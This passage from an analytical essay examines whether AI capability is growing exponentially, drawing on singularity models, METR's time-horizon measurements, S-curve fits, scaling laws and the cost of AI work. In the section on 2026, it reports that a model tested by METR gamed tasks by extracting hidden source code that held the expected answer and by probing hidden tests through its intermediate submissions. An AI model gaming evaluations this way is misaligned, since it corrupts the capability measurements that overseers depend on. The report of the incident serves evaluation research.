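He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how infinitely many steps could fit into a finite time. The proof has three cases. If only finitely many rounds fit in before a date, A is still finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds fit in but their gains have a finite total, A is finite too. If infinitely many rounds fit in and their gains have no finite total, A passes every finite level by the time the rounds are complete.

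Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … of a year. A million rounds take just over 14 years, but the total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years, and there is a singularity even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The gains per round, which get most of the attention in discussions of an intelligence explosion, hardly affect whether growth is singular.

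A fixed minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. If every round takes at least a day, at most 366 fit into a year, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. Ord thinks such a minimum very likely exists. Some rounds of improvement are extremely quick, but they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and they would soon run out of gains unless the slower parts improved too. His result also holds in a continuous model where the speed of progress depends on capability a fixed time earlier.

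### Solomonoff's doublings

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model in which each round of improvement is shorter than the last. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose the researchers who make computers faster are AI systems running on those computers, and they take two years to double computing speed. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

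Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because someone still has to manufacture the new chips. The first four doublings take three years and nine months, as before, but the fifth takes three months instead of about six and a half weeks. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. The table compares this case with a minimum of one year per doubling, and with human researchers who always need two years.

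| Years elapsed | Human researchers only | Minimum of one year | Minimum of three months | No minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | infinite |
| 6 | 8 | 32 | 8,192 | – |
| 10 | 32 | 512 | 537 million | – |

The three-month minimum removes the singularity but still allows growth by a factor of more than 500 million in ten years, compared with 32 for the human researchers. Lengthening the minimum to one year reduces the factor to 512. A society living through these changes would care much more about how long the minimum was than about whether there was one. In reality, physical limits and shortages of money would probably stop growth at the three-month pace well before year ten.

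The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also accounts for spending. The cost of computing halves every four years at first, and every two years once AI has doubled the effective size of the computer science community. If each year's budget could buy machines equal to that community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget, the singularity takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

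Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, so he did not take this one literally. But he thought it very likely that the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case. To convey what that would be like, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and large computers all arriving in a single year.

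Ord sketches a similar course that a real intelligence explosion could take. Progress begins as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential only in this phase. Once generation times can fall no further, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it eventually levels off as it nears a ceiling. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off such an explosion.

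### Felten's objection

The computer scientist Ed Felten reached a similar conclusion about infinite growth in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He noted that a literal singularity would need doubling times that shrink to zero, and he knew of no theoretical reason to expect that. He wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially, and that even super-exponential growth need not produce a singularity.

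The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially over the long run. Annual population growth, for example, rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) found the same pattern in both population and economic output. So Christiano was right about the history, and Solomonoff and Moravec had already supplied the kind of theory that Felten said he did not know of. But Felten's conclusion stands, because population stopped following its hyperbolic curve before reaching the singularity, and a minimum generation time would similarly limit AI. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity.

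In a second post, Felten noted that the Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. He took this as a sign that exponential inputs may yield only linear gains in intelligence. Ord replies to claims of this kind that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it is unclear which description is better.

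A singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. It can disappear on other scales. For example, if a machine's average time between failures rises to infinity, its success rate rises only to 100%. Ord applies this to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task an AI completes with a stated probability, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the AI might still be worse than a person at learning new skills or at original work.

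### Fast growth without a singularity

Growth can be dangerous without being singular. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace, so a law that took three years to pass would be thirty years of progress behind when it took effect.

A government also could not wait for the data to show whether growth was singular, because that depends on the whole curve, including the part still to come. Suppose that some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If growth followed the equation dA/dt = kA^r, this acceleration would point to a coming singularity. But if the monthly growth rate instead kept rising by 10 percentage points, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Generation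 times give more information about what is possible, so Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report theirs.

An exponential curve has no special point at which danger begins. The position of the apparent knee on a chart, where a flat line turns sharply upward, depends on the scale. If the chart ends ten doublings earlier and the vertical axis is magnified 1,024 times, the line looks the same. Felten wrote that exponential growth is very common and that only its rate can be remarkable.

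An exponential curve has no equivalent of t*, the date at which a hyperbola goes to infinity, so people who hold the exponential-risk view have to identify the levels of capability at which particular harms become possible and estimate when AI will reach them. With steady exponential growth, the estimate of the level can be rough. If the dangerous level is ten times higher than they thought, AI reaches it only 3.3 doublings later, or a little over three years with a doubling time of one year. Mistakes about the doubling time matter more when the level is far off. A thousandfold rise takes ten years if capability doubles every year, and twenty if it doubles every two.

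## Is AI capability growing exponentially?

The best-known doubling time for AI capability comes from METR, a research non-profit. Compute can be counted in operations, but capability has no natural unit, so METR measures it by how long tasks take people. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%.

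### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear criteria for success that a program can check, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a working day.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid timings for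 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and runs it six times on each task. METR uses staff and automated checks to look for runs in which the model cheated, and normally counts those runs as failures.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve amounts to a simple formula:

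odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1 (a 50% chance). Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 1. Its odds are 1 to 2 (33%) on a two-hour task, 2 to 1 (67%) on a half-hour task, and 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

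A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

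The human times are also for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster. Most real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

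### The doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and reported that how long a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR found that an exponential curve fitted this trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using a suite expanded from 170 tasks to 228, with twice as many tasks that take people eight hours or more. The estimated doubling time stayed the same overall but fell for the recent period.

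| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The "new" figure in the first row still relies on old measurements for models from before 2023, because METR couldn't easily rerun them.

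A pure exponential would have the same doubling time in every row. These doubling times shrink under both sets of tasks, so growth was either super-exponential or switched to a faster exponential around 2024. But the evidence for a faster pace is thin. METR re-measured only 14 models, and the choice of tasks affected the result. Under the new suite, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

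Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, had not accelerated in the same way, though Epoch AI had little data on it from before the first reasoning models. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning, or training a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

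The human timings are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if every human time is wrong by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth from one model to the next is unaffected. The trend would change only if the error grew with task length. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

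### How the measure broke down in 2026

The new suite stayed useful for only a few months. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could complete almost every task in it.

Saturation is a problem because the fit finds the 50% point by comparing tasks that a model mostly completes with tasks that it mostly fails. If few tasks are too hard for the model, the results on those few determine where the point falls. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gives the estimated horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, its predecessor, was released two and a half months earlier and had a horizon of about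 five hours. The low end of the interval would mean almost no progress between the two models, and the high end would mean more than three doublings.

Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian say the model was the last point in the series.

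In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
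|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because of other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable way to judge one model when the estimates were unreliable. But because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result cannot also count as evidence that the trend continued.

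On 20 November 2026, METR replaced the suite with one that includes much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the post announcing the change, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

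The update also tested work that depends on judgement, with much weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score them. The researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend has therefore continued on tasks with checkable answers, but there is no comparable trend for other tasks.

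### An S-curve through the same points

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, challenged METR's interpretation. METR had reported that if horizons followed an S-curve, its turning point was far in the future. Ge and the Bastanis fitted their own S-curve to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They estimated that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

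Their S-curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential. Its typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for the exponential. But this measures how well each curve fits data that its makers already had. Because the S-curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, the S-curve should fit somewhat better even if it predicts no better.

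The choice of error matters more. Ge and the Bastanis minimised the squared error in the raw horizons, while METR minimised the error in their logarithms. In raw minutes, a curve that puts a four-minute horizon at eight minutes is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors, while one that puts a 173-minute horizon at 190 minutes is wrong by 10% and adds 289. A fit in raw time therefore follows the last few models closely and is barely affected by the first several years, which are most of the evidence for exponential growth. A fit in logarithms gives a 10% error the same weight at every length, so it is the natural choice for testing whether a quantity grows by a constant percentage. Comparing the two fits by their error in raw minutes favours the S-curve, because METR never tried to minimise that error. Ge and the Bastanis acknowledge that this makes the comparison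 unfair.

The S-curve can also be tested against later models. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. That puts the height at the turning point in early June at about 100 minutes, and the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes.

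METR had already published a higher figure on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the S-curve appeared, when it estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The interval ran from 110 minutes to about 21 hours, so that estimate alone did not rule out the S-curve. METR's later estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Part of the difference comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised the estimates for most recent models. On the new tasks, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of about five and a half hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is still more than twice that, though the low end of its interval is just below it. A horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, is about seven times the adjusted ceiling. If AI progress is following an S-curve, its turning point was not in June 2025.

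Ge and the Bastanis called continued exponential growth plausible, but they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. Their paper also includes a second model, which gives a different forecast.

In this model, a horizon is the product of two components: the abilities of the underlying language model and the extra ability it gains from training to reason. Each component follows its own S-curve. They multiply because reasoning makes a good model much better but helps a poor one little. The product of several S-curves can look exponential. For example, if three technologies each raise capability tenfold in a year and then stop improving, and one starts each year, capability rises tenfold a year for three years. In the third year, the total doesn't show that two of the three have already stopped improving. Growth then ends unless somebody invents a fourth. The paper proves a general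 version of this result for S-curves with evenly spaced turning points.

When fitted to METR's data, the model places the turning point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. So although the high horizons of early 2026 are strong evidence against the simple S-curve, they provide little evidence about this model's forecast of a plateau.

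The reports from November count against the model. If basic ability has levelled off and reasoning is halfway up its curve, the horizon can at most double again. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is more than three times that of Opus 4.6 in February, and horizons are reportedly still doubling every 3.6 months. But Ge and the Bastanis expected a plateau only if there was no other breakthrough as important as reasoning. Someone could say that such a breakthrough has happened and add a third component, which makes the model hard to refute. Still, the model includes something the exponential leaves out, which is that a trend made of successive inventions lasts only as long as the inventions keep coming. A line through past horizons can't show whether another is coming.

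### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, which testing bodies developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model gets an ability score, each task gets a difficulty score, and the gap between the two determines the chance of success. A task counts as difficult if even strong models fail it, however long it takes a person. They could then plot difficulty against human time and estimate the shape of the curve from the data.

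Task difficulty rises fairly steadily with length across most of the range, but barely rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curve to some families of tasks and predicted success on the others. Both of their versions were more accurate than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

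The flat stretch did not undermine the exponential trend, even though models of the GPT-4 era passed through it. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability scores against time, and after a simple rescaling the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's fit uses a model's results on every task, short and long, so the flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of the length of task that models of that period could complete.

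The finding matters more for forecasts, because nobody has measured how difficulty rises with length for tasks of a month or a year, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same pattern to continue. If difficulty again rises little with length in that range, a modest gain in ability could extend horizons from weeks to years, but if it rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

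Cotra suggests a reason to expect a flat stretch. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and a project that takes several person-years always has smaller milestones. She compares long projects to a school test of a hundred questions, which is a hundred 30-second tasks. If most year-long projects are like this, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to organise themselves to do much longer ones. Their measured horizon would then grow super-exponentially without a comparable jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

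In some other fields too, how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two correlate weakly on tasks that involve understanding videos, and a later study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. A doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete may mean little for such work.

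### A straight line on another scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability. It has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Like Nguyen and Fithian's scores, the index comes from item-response theory, but Epoch AI does not convert its points into hours or any other outside unit.

Over the same period, METR's horizons grew exponentially. The two results are compatible because scores from item-response theory, like Elo ratings in chess, are logarithmic. The table shows an imaginary model whose odds of success on a task start even and double every year. Each doubling adds ten points to its score.

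| Year | Odds of success | Points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 20 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 30 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 40 | 94% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 50 | 97% |

All three columns describe the same progress, but only the odds grow exponentially. In METR's formula, if β stays the same, doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success on every task by a fixed factor. A steady rise in points therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours.

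Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has the equal units needed to settle whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat at any temperature, but nobody knows whether one more point, or one more doubling of the horizon, is always the same amount of extra capability. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" both assume a scale with equal units. If Lewis is right, sceptics can't strengthen their case by pointing to the straight line, because it doesn't show the true shape of progress any more than the exponential does.

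A change of pace on a single scale is still informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an internal version of the Epoch index to measure progress at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months. If points on the index correspond to doublings of the horizon, then twice the pace means half the doubling time. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well the other evidence supports the index.

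### How the extrapolations have fared

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a forecast of the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and raised her central guess to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

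In early March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. METR then had 19 software engineering tasks in its suite that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and her new guess was over 100 hours.

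| Forecast | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of the simple S-curve, adjusted to METR's newer tasks | about 5½ hours |
| Trend since 2019, extended to December 2026 | under 20 hours |
| Cotra's central guess in January, for December 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra's guess in March, for December 2026 | over 100 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 | about 40 hours |

The long-run exponential forecast was too low by a factor of about two, and the simple S-curve was too low by much more. The reported figure is at the upper end of the range Cotra considered likely in January, so her central estimate was too low, but her forecast was not absurd. Her revision may be an overcorrection. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since March and models stronger than GPT-6 Astra have come out. It also covers only one year of unusually fast progress, when a forecaster who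 always guessed high would have looked good.

Extrapolations have done worse against records of AI use inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on the Epoch index to estimate their METR horizons, then compared these with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If practical ability were growing as fast as METR's measure, which doubles every 3.6 months, it would be about a year and a half behind. That would delay the exponential-risk view's predictions without refuting them. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

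Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the organisation's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index, met the standard it sets for employees.

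## The rising cost of each step forward

Time horizons have grown exponentially while companies multiplied their spending on AI. How long this growth can last depends partly on what each further step costs. Estimates of that cost usually start from the scaling laws behind Amodei's forecast.

### What a scaling law measures

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its error as a "loss", which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A scaling law relates the loss to the resources used in training. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, among them Amodei, found that the loss fell as a small power of compute:

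L = k / C^0.05

L is the loss, C is compute and k is a constant. Because 0.05 is 1/20, halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord writes that halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much data, or 8,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Even a 10% cut in the loss takes about eight times the compute. The outlook is slightly worse in Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, because their curve bends and gains at large scale take more resources than a power law predicts. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that developers had already halved the error once. He said a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and a third would probably be "game over".

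However, the loss is a logarithmic measure, so halving it is a larger improvement than it sounds. On OpenAI's chart the loss falls from 6, where the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 400, to 3, where it gave about 1 in 20. Small reductions in loss have also come with large changes in what models can do. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the formula, each of those steps would cut the loss by only 19%, yet users could easily see the improvement.

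### From compute to capability

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Read literally, this means that each fixed increase in compute multiplies capability. The scaling laws for loss describe nearly the opposite relationship, in which each fixed improvement requires multiplying the compute. Amodei more likely means that capability grows exponentially over time as companies use more compute. That can be true, but it requires three things that the scaling laws do not provide.

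One way a power law can produce exponential growth in capability is through a growing budget for compute. If capability is proportional to C^a, where C is compute, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, capability grows by a factor of g^a each year. Ord suggests treating the reciprocal of the loss as a measure of accuracy. With compute growing fivefold a year, accuracy grows by a factor of 5^0.05, or about 8% a year, and doubles every 8.6 years. This growth is exponential, but too slow to prompt calls for urgent laws. It also comes entirely from the growth in compute, so under this formula accuracy would stop improving if compute stopped growing.

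Better algorithms also help. Ord uses Epoch AI's estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. With compute itself growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the error halves about every five years. Ord argues that better algorithms lower the constant in the formula but not the exponent, so each further halving of the error still takes a million times more effective compute.

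The remaining requirement is a measure of capability that rises much more steeply with compute than accuracy does. METR's time horizon may be one. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If training and experiments keep a constant share of all research compute, R, then

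growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of R

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so c was close to 1, and each doubling of research compute came with roughly one doubling of the horizon.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and one slope fitted both families well, although the line flattened slightly for the largest models. This supports Amodei's sentence for time horizons if compute keeps growing, but not for maths scores or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rise in a straight line over time.

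The constant c may also change. Horizons have reportedly grown about tenfold a year, faster than anyone's compute. Training models to reason may have raised the return on each unit of compute, or METR's tasks may suit the newest models unusually well. Either way, a forecast based on the years before 2025 could underestimate how fast horizons grow. Whitfill and colleagues calculated that if OpenAI's compute followed the company's own projections, with growth slowing from about 2028, AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. They assumed that compute limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out an explosion driven by AI researchers alone.

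### What an hour of AI work costs

A developer pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over all its users, but pays again every time the model runs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimates that the number of tokens models generate per task has grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. METR's headline horizons show the best a model can do almost regardless of expense. Ord argues that if the expense grows faster than the horizon, the trend becomes like Formula 1, showing "what is possible, but not what is practical".

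Ord defined an AI agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the time the task takes a human. He could not get this figure directly from METR, because METR often keeps a model running long after extra spending has stopped helping. Instead, he took a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grew with its budget and drew lines on it for different hourly costs.

At the cheapest points on their curves, xAI's Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the models' limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.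 He warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from that of the older o1.

A published reply to Ord uses METR's records of individual runs and reaches the opposite conclusion. For tasks that each model completed at lengths close to its own horizon, it divides the cost of the AI's work by what a person would have cost. The ratio is about 3% for current frontier models and has not risen as horizons have grown. The reply also recalculates horizons by counting only successes that cost less than a set fraction of the human price. The horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024 without a cap, and almost as fast with a cap of 1/32 of human cost.

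The two methods calculate hourly cost differently. Ord took the largest budget a model could use on any task and divided it by the model's horizon. But the horizon also depends on the model's successes with much longer tasks, which need a larger budget. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. In effect, he divided the price of a four-hour task by about an hour and a half. According to the reply, this overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, so the apparent trend could come from the method.

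The reply is more convincing about the trend because it uses the cost of real attempts at tasks of the right length. Its 3% figure is less certain because the reply estimates costs from token counts and list prices, and mostly counts successes, which may be the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raised the figures for several of OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed most others little. A customer would also have to find out which half of the attempts failed. If an engineer takes five hours to check a 40-hour task, the check costs 12.5% of the human price, about four times as much as the AI's attempt.

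METR could settle most of the disagreement by publishing the billed cost of every run, including failures, for many models using the same software and the same tasks. Researchers could then plot horizons against release dates at several fixed spending caps to see whether the gap between capped and uncapped horizons widens, as Ord's argument implies, or stays steady, as the reply implies. The test should include tasks of a week or more, because the existing evidence comes mainly from tasks of a few hours.

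### Two prices of AI

Part of the confusion about cost comes from mixing up the price of the hardest task AI can do with the price of a fixed task. If AI costs 3% of the human price at its horizon and an engineer costs $120 an hour, the hardest task costs $3.60 when the horizon is one hour and $144 when it is 40 hours. The price of the hardest task grows as fast as the horizon, even though the cost per hour stays the same.

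The cost of having AI do a given task falls rapidly. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI's reply to another of Ord's essays, compares two models that each solved about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million, but each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it costs $500 two years later.

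Other estimates are higher. David Roodman and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that AI's price fell 13-fold over a year. An older Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and the copies tend to do better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

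*AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) compares AI pricing to the pricing of cars by model year, where old capabilities lose value while the newest stay expensive. Total spending can rise even as prices fall. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use is growing faster than costs are dropping, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource. For the exponential-risk view, the price of a fixed task matters most when a capability is dangerous, because a criminal who cannot afford it this year may be able to in two years. The cost of the hardest task matters more for how soon such a capability first appears.

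### What companies are spending

The table gives recent growth rates for the inputs to AI.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | about 3-fold |
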